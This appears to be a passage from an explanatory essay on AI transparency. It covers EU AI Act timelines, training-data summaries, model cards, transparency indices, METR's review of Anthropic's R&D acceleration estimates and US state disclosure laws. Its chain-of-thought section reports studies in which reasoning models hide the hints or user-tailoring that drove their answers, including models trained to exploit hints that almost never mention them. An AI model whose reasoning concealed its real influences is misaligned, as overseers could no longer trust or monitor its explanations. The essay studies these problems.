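The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the delayed dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are parts of regulated products. The Omnibus cites late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

It postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out what their providers and deployers must do. The articles on registration, complaints and explanations are in other parts, so Future of Life Institute's *Article 49* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for registration. But until the definition applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so there are none to register or ask about. Someone turned down for a benefit today therefore almost certainly cannot use Article 86. People can already complain about breaches of rules that do apply,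 such as the duty to label deepfakes.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the high-risk duties take effect for that type of system can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lender that buys such a credit scorer in 2029 would have no duties to its customers under these rules. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If an office installed a benefits model like the Dutch one now and left it unchanged, it could therefore use the model until then without an impact assessment, a database entry or an explanation under the Act, although the GDPR would still apply.

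### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Other companies build these models into their own products. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Developers must keep technical documentation that covers a model's design and size, how they trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. They have to share it only if the AI Office or a national authority asks. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version about what it can and cannot do. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from both duties unless it is among the most powerful. The Commission can also test a model itself, using an interface or the source code. Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations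 and Proceedings* (2026) reproduces detailed rules for such tests, including how the Commission chooses independent experts to help. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

The public receives a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Developers of open models have to publish one too. The Commission's template, from July 2025, asks for:

- the rough amount of data of each kind, with three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion;
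- the names of large public datasets;
- whether the developer licensed data from rights holders or got it from other private sources;
- the names of its web crawlers, when they collected data, and the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content taken (small companies may list fewer);
- whether it used data from its own customers, or text generated by other models;
- what it did to respect copyright holders' objections and to remove illegal content.

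The template does not require developers to list individual works or pages, the amount taken from each domain, or how heavily each source counted in training. Its ranges for the amount of training data are also very wide. Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities released in September 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and falls in the same range as a model trained on ten times as much. Its developers have published a summary that follows the template and released the means to reconstruct the training data, so readers can check the summary but have little need for it. When a model's training data are secret, the summary may be the only information about the data that outsiders get.

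In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise both the EU's rule and a similar Californian law, AB 2013. That law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including whether these contain personal information or copyrighted material. The researchers identify three gaps: between a law's goals and the disclosures it requires, between those requirements and their enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in company behaviour or public understanding.

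The gap between goals and required disclosure is clearest for copyright, since the EU intended its summary to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Suppose a novelist has put her stories on a small personal website, and a developer's crawler took content from 5 million domains. The summary lists the 500,000 largest sources, and hers is probably not among them. Even if it were, she would not know which stories the developer took. To find out, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. Broader kinds of access would let her see samples of the data or the full dataset. Neither law requires developers of general-purpose models to give the public any of these three kinds of access. The summary is more useful to a large publisher, which may find its domain on the list and have lawyers who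 can demand the remaining information.

Checking a summary from outside is very difficult. A model can learn from a book and never reproduce it, so failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the book wasn't used. Questioning a model also can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Shen and colleagues distinguish checking whether the developer used the sources it lists from checking whether it listed all the sources it used. Statistical tests can help with the first, if the checker has the data. Omissions are much harder to find, because the checker has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

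Their comparison with food labels suggests how much enforcement matters. Nobody can buy a model and measure its training data the way an inspector can buy a packet of biscuits and measure the sugar. The AI Office could demand the documentation behind a summary and compare the two, but according to the Act's preamble, it should not check the training data work by work for copyright violations.

Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. This matters less if publishers, researchers and journalists read the summaries on everyone's behalf, but the summaries could still be too vague to act on. Shen and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require companies to disclose more, or that computer scientists could develop methods that let outsiders verify a claim about the data without seeing all of it.

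For now, they expect that pressure to check a summary may have to come from people who know it is wrong, such as data workers or the companies that sold the data. The Act gives companies that build on a model a specific right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. Data workers have no such right, but since November 2025 the office has run an online channel where people who work with a developer can report violations anonymously.

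## AI developers' reports on their own models

AI developers were publishing reports on their own models well before the AI Act required any. The usual format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In that paper, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model should come with a model card, a page or two stating what the model is for, what data went into it, and how well it performs.

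Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups of people. Their paper includes a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) acknowledges that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggests outside audits as a supplement. Model cards have since become common, but *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 of them that found the information uneven and often lacking.

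### Longer documents, same writers

A system card describes a model together with the filters, standing instructions and rules about who may use it that its developer adds to make a chatbot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and described harmful answers that early versions had given. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) points out that the accompanying technical report gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or training data. OpenAI's document had more on how the model behaved than the two-page card of 2019, but less on how the company had made it, since the earlier card had included a section on training data.

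Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now also publishes risk reports. A system card mostly lists tests and their results, whereas in a risk report the company argues for a conclusion about how much danger its models pose with its safeguards in place. The second regular report came out in August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it is 186 pages long and raises the estimated risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A company's report on itself can therefore include unfavorable facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

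Few users will read a 186-page report. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28 percent of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders. The researchers recruited many participants online or through acquaintances, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. But the gap is unsurprising, because builders design most of these documents.

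Developers write all of these reports themselves, and outsiders check parts of them. Some outsiders test models before release. One is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Governments also run testing bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

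These tests depend on what the developer provides and when. The British institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model, according to Transformer's opinion piece *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic later declined to submit its newest model to a British institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

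Outsiders can also review the argument of a report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public would miss. METR (2026) was less favourable about Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI might take over much of AI research, concluding, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. The sample was small and the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

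The February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Counting what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies by how much they publish about their foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model. The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the model's size, and each is worth one point. In the first edition, 32 indicators covered the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

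For that edition, Bommasani and colleagues searched public sources by a fixed procedure and scored ten developers on their flagship models. They then let the companies contest the results, and eight did. On average, developers earned 62 percent of the points for describing what their models could do but only 24 percent for describing risks. No developer offered an outside or reproducible assessment of whether its safeguards worked. Developers that released their models' weights earned 53 percent of the points for disclosures about data, labour and computing power, compared with 9 percent for the others.

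The average score then rose steeply and fell again:

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | The researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | Company reports, or the researchers' search |

The eight developers assessed in both 2023 and 2024 gained an average of 19 points on the same indicators. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) recounts that the researchers had changed their method by asking companies to submit reports, which 14 did. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to about 17 indicators. The public did learn more, though mainly because the researchers had sent companies a list of questions and told them their answers would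 be scored.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers revised the indicators and added tougher ones, for example on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies that appeared in both editions fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49, and the harder indicators could account for some of that. The 17-point fall is therefore weak evidence that companies have not improved, although Smith and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

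Some companies' scores changed too much for new indicators to be a likely explanation. Meta fell from 60 to 31 after releasing its Llama 4 models without a technical report, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, so a company that wanted to meet the new indicators could. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

The Index mostly records whether a developer has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true, so a company that misreports its energy use would normally get the same point as one that measures it correctly. The Index also weights all indicators equally, although a description of a model's worst risks may matter more to the public than a list of the countries where people use it.

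### When silence gives a company away

The developers in the 2023 Index disclosed more about abilities than about risks, and one might expect any company to keep bad results to itself. Yet in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that under certain conditions nearly every seller will reveal what it knows, without any law. Suppose that developers test their models for some danger, and that the results are equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. Every developer wants to look safe. Everybody knows that all of them have tested, and anyone can verify a published result. The argument then runs as follows:

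1. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average risk, which is 25 percent. Developers with 10 or 20 percent look safer than that if they publish, so they do.
2. Readers now know that a silent developer has a result of 30 or 40, and assume 35. A developer with 30 is better off publishing.
3. Only developers with 40 percent are left. They gain nothing by staying silent, because readers know what their silence means.

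Economists call this unravelling. It depends heavily on everyone knowing that results exist. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when a company may have nothing to disclose. Imagine 800 developers, of which 400 have no result. The other 400 have tested, with 100 at each level. Those at 10 and 20 publish as before, which leaves 600 silent. Readers cannot tell the untested from the rest, and the untested have an average risk of 25, so the average risk of a silent developer is

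(400 × 25 + 100 × 30 + 100 × 40) / 600 ≈ 28.3

A developer with a result of 30 now looks slightly better by keeping quiet, and one with 40 looks much better. Readers can't tell either of them from a company that has nothing to report, so the unravelling stops halfway.

More testing can restart disclosure. If 600 of the 800 developers had results, 150 at each level, the average risk among silent developers would be 31 once those at 10 and 20 had published, so those at 30 would publish too. In this example, developers at 30 start publishing when two-thirds of all developers have results. Those at 40 can keep hiding their results as long as a developer might plausibly have none, though readers grow more suspicious of silence as testing spreads.

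A law that made all 800 developers test their models and publish the results would reveal every developer whose model scored 30 or 40. A duty only to test would achieve almost as much if readers knew about it and could verify results, because no company could then pretend to have none. A duty to publish without a duty to test might do harm, because a developer that suspected its model would score 40 could avoid the test, and then neither the public nor the developer would learn the score.

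Real disclosures fall short of the theory in several ways. A developer usually designs its own test, so a result of 10 may mean a safe model or an easy test. Companies can also have an innocent reason to withhold a result. Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that if publishing helps competitors, even a company with fairly good news may keep it private, so readers can infer less from silence.

Readers may also fail to suspect bad news when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, describes laboratory games in which one player could reveal or withhold a secret number and another had to guess it. The guessers were too trusting when the first player withheld the number. Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them voluntarily,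 while most of the fattier dressings had none. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that sales of the fattiest dressings fell once all dressings needed a label, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, that AI had made its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors on the day the report came out. The company almost certainly had data on the speedup, which matters for safety because models that help to build better models could improve faster than people can test and control them.

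Anthropic had meanwhile invited METR to look at the data. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, until late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, headcount, and records of computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

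METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

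Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, developed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

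Brinsa also describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run it, and the experiment may not work. If Anthropic had published only the poll results, readers would have greatly overestimated the company's progress, even though the figure was true.

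### What Anthropic removed

The agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

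Readers still have METR's estimate and its range, its reasons for thinking the estimate could be wrong, and an outline of what is missing. They also know that the team did not fully agree, and that one member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But readers cannot weigh the removed evidence themselves. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

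Anthropic could also limit METR's access by declining individual requests. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike an auditor with legal powers, METR depends on companies to let it in, and it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they do so again.

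Even so, the access let METR check Anthropic's public statement against a private version of the August report. METR did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment. Brinsa compares the wording of the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just under 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the public version, Anthropic said only that the factor was not yet 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

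*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But it said plainly that the company had not crossed the line, and left out that the estimate was close to the line, with real doubt about which side was right. Similarly, the invented lender truthfully told its applicant about her income but left out her district.

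METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the company might have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

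METR's correction came almost four months after the end of the period the August report covered. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so when it came out.

### The reason for redacting, and a parliament's reply

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is partly an ordinary trade-secrets argument, and it fits Verrecchia's explanation for why a company with nothing shameful to hide might withhold information. But the public also has an interest in the secrecy. If a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research helped rivals do the same, publishing it would worsen the danger that METR was investigating. Outsiders cannot judge how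 much of the removed material would have this effect without reading it.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

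Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction seems right, because the company's reason supports keeping the evidence from competitors but not from members of parliament. The committee has eleven members as well as staff, so a leak is more likely than from a small team of evaluators, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report in a closed room. In Bovens's terms, the committee is a forum that has some information and can ask questions, but has little power to force an answer. *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's own report of 18 November 2026, lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory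 powers to examine models and of independent verification of safety claims.

Much of this case fits the argument of Busuioc and colleagues, since the company under scrutiny decided what the public could see. But the arrangement with METR weakens their premise that nobody outside checks an explanation against the system. METR checked the August report against internal data and publicly contradicted it, which it could do because it had access and controlled its own conclusions. Those conclusions would have been more credible if another reviewer could have seen the same evidence.

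### What three American states require

METR's access was voluntary. In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, but in the United States the main duties to disclose come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They have to:

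- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, update it at least once a year if needed, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and the results, and states how far outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
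- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such risks. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the public is to get a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

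SB 53 in effect makes system cards and safety policies legal duties for the largest developers. A developer has to describe its assessments and summarise what it found, so in the example with four risk levels it would be harder to pretend that no result exists. But each developer still chooses its own tests, thresholds and wording, so a company at 40 percent could adopt a framework with an easier test. A dangerous model would also not need a report if it was trained with too few calculations to count as a frontier model.

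SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles METR's table of missing evidence, except that the company writes the description. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. To prove a violation, the state's attorney general would need to know what the company knew, probably from employees or internal documents.

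New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. The shorter deadline may let the state act while an incident is ongoing, although a company will often know little about the cause after three days.

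Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, from 2028, also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. A developer that dislikes the findings cannot withdraw from these audits, as it could from a voluntary arrangement such as Anthropic's invitation to METR. But an audit could still be narrow, confirming that a developer followed its own framework without assessing whether the framework's tests were any good. An auditor who sees the same kind of evidence as METR may also be no freer to publish it.

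## The reasoning text that chatbots show their users

A system card describes a model in general. Many chatbots also show their users text about a particular answer, often under a heading such as "Thinking". In this text, the program seems to try an idea, find a mistake and start again. The company's staff did not write the text, so it appears to show directly how the system reached its answer.

### Text that does part of the work

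A language model produces one token at a time and calculates each from all the text so far. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and then calculates its answer partly from this text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model first works out that the third side is 13, then adds the three sides to get 30. Developers encourage this kind of reasoning by having models attempt many problems and reinforcing the text they write before correct answers.

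Reasoning text is more likely to show the real reason for an answer than the output of SHAP or LIME, which a separate program calculates after the decision. The model uses this text to produce its answer, so changing a number halfway through a written calculation would probably change the answer too. But the training that teaches models to reason this way mainly rewards correct answers, not accurate descriptions of how the model found them, and most of the calculation behind each token is never written down.

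*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that words normally used for human thinking, such as "reasoning" and "thought", can make a chatbot's output seem more trustworthy, even when the text is incomplete, filtered or wrong about how the chatbot produced its answer.

A chatbot's reasoning text may leave out what produced the answer, and the company may show users only a summary of that text. Suppose the invented lender replaced its formula with a reasoning model, which refused the applicant mainly because she lives in district P. She would read the same sentence about her income whether the full text discussed only income or also mentioned the district and the summary left it out.

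### Slipping in a hint

Researchers can test whether the text leaves something out without examining the model's internal calculations:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases mention the hint.

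Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they preceded the question with worked examples whose correct answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percent. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic instead changed the reasoning text, cutting it short or inserting mistakes. How much the answer depended on the text varied greatly by task.

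Developers had not yet trained those models to reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that had this training, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, the text acknowledged it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. More training on getting answers right made the text acknowledge hints only a little more often before the improvement levelled off. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more, but its text mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

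### Newer models, and the trouble with counting

Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. In one, an AI judge decided whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to three AI judges.

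| Hint in favor of a wrong answer | Judge: text relies on it | Word search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

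How often the texts acknowledged the professor's opinion depends on what counts as acknowledgement. By the looser measure, nearly all of them did, but the stricter judge found that only about half treated the opinion as a reason for the answer. The others might mention the professor and then present an argument from chemistry as decisive.

By the stricter measure, individual models' rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but nobody should quote one as a fixed property of a model.

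Hints in a test are also unusually easy to notice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, in which a chatbot looks through a user's emails or browsing history. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave the chatbot evidence of the user's politics, then checked whether its answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

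The 15 open-weight models tested included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. For every model, the decision appeared in the reasoning text less often when the model had to infer the user's politics from raw material than when it got a plain summary. The decision also appeared less often when the same evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. This second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and an instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed it for only seven models. The text is therefore less likely to mention an influence when readers are unlikely to know of it already.

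### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues call reasoning text a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They admit that the last condition is not strict, since a text could accurately describe bad reasoning. Text is unfaithful if, for example, a model writes that a triangle's third side is 16, then uses the correct 13 in the next line without noting the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

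Hint experiments mainly test whether the text is complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is fair because no text of readable length could list everything that influenced an answer, and the steps it does contain may have been necessary to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

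Which word is right matters less to someone who relies on the text as a reason. A chain of thought that describes genuine steps but omits the professor's opinion has the same defect as the lender's letter about income, although here the omission may not have been deliberate.

Many researchers nevertheless treat the text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7 percent of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the text reflecting a model's real process. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI and 3 of the 13 on law and finance.

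### Which companies show the text

OpenAI withheld the full reasoning text from the start. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, announced that users would see a summary written by a model. Google and Anthropic at first showed the full text and later stopped. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that software developers had used Gemini's full text to find out where an answer went wrong, and that one group called its removal a "massive regression". Anthropic provided the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and switched to summaries with Claude 4, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

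The table shows what software developers who build on these models can get. The companies' own apps may differ.

| Company | At first | Now | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing (summary only in ChatGPT) | Summary on request, sometimes only after the customer verifies its identity | User experience, competition, monitoring; also safety |
| Google | Full text (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Summary on request | None in its documentation |
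| Anthropic | Full text (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Summary; on newer models, only on request | Preventing misuse |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Full text | Full text | – |

The current rules in the table come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Anthropic's *Thinking*. The last row is based on *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). All three American companies charge customers for the hidden tokens, so customers learn how long the hidden text was but cannot read it. For Claude models, the hidden text is about five times as long as the summary, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

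At Anthropic, the summary is written by a different model from the one that answered the question. The company says that the summary preserves the key ideas, but outsiders have no full text to compare it with. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) mentions that early OpenAI summaries were sometimes wrong. OpenAI began showing more detail in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning text visible, which suggests that competition can push companies towards openness as well as secrecy.

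### The reasons for hiding it

The competitive reason for hiding reasoning text is that a rival can train its own model on it and so copy an ability that was expensive to develop. As with Anthropic's redactions, this reason is weaker when the text would go only to a court or a few approved researchers.

The safety reason is also plausible. A model may write out dangerous details in its reasoning before it refuses a request. OpenAI had not trained the reasoning text to follow its rules and did not want to show it to users.

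One of OpenAI's arguments for hiding the text is that this protects its value as evidence. If users could read it, the company would want to train it to be polite and to comply with its policies, which might make the text look better without making the model behave better. OpenAI therefore did not train the text in these ways and kept it private, so that its staff could look for signs of problems such as manipulation.

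Greenspan made a similar argument against publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts, but he was worried that speakers would change what they said if they expected readers, whereas here the text would change mostly because the company chose to train it. OpenAI could publish the text and promise not to train it. If complaints about rude or alarming passages made that promise too hard to keep, OpenAI could release a sample after a delay, as the Fed does, or let outside researchers read the text in confidence. OpenAI acknowledged that the argument also assumes the text reflects what the model does.

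### Models that anyone can download

Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computers can read everything it writes. OpenAI offers such models, called gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to process their full reasoning text, which OpenAI does not provide for the models on its own servers. Readers of the full text do not have to rely on the company's summary, but there is still a gap between the text and the model's calculations. In Young's test, the text from gpt-oss-120B failed to acknowledge about 15 percent of the hints that changed its answer, by the stricter measure.

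Using a rough word search, Young found apparent acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts across the 12 models, but in only 28.6 percent of final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may partly reflect the instructions, which asked the models to select exactly one answer, not to justify it. Either way, people who see only the answer miss most of these acknowledgements.

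Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, the people affected by its use may not see its reasoning text. A benefits office, for example, could run DeepSeek on its own computers and not show the reasoning text to claimants.

Some reasoning may never become text. In September 2026, news reports claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used the technique. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, questions whether the technique has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. If models do more of their reasoning in such loops, publishing the full text will reveal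 less of it.

### Using the text as a reason

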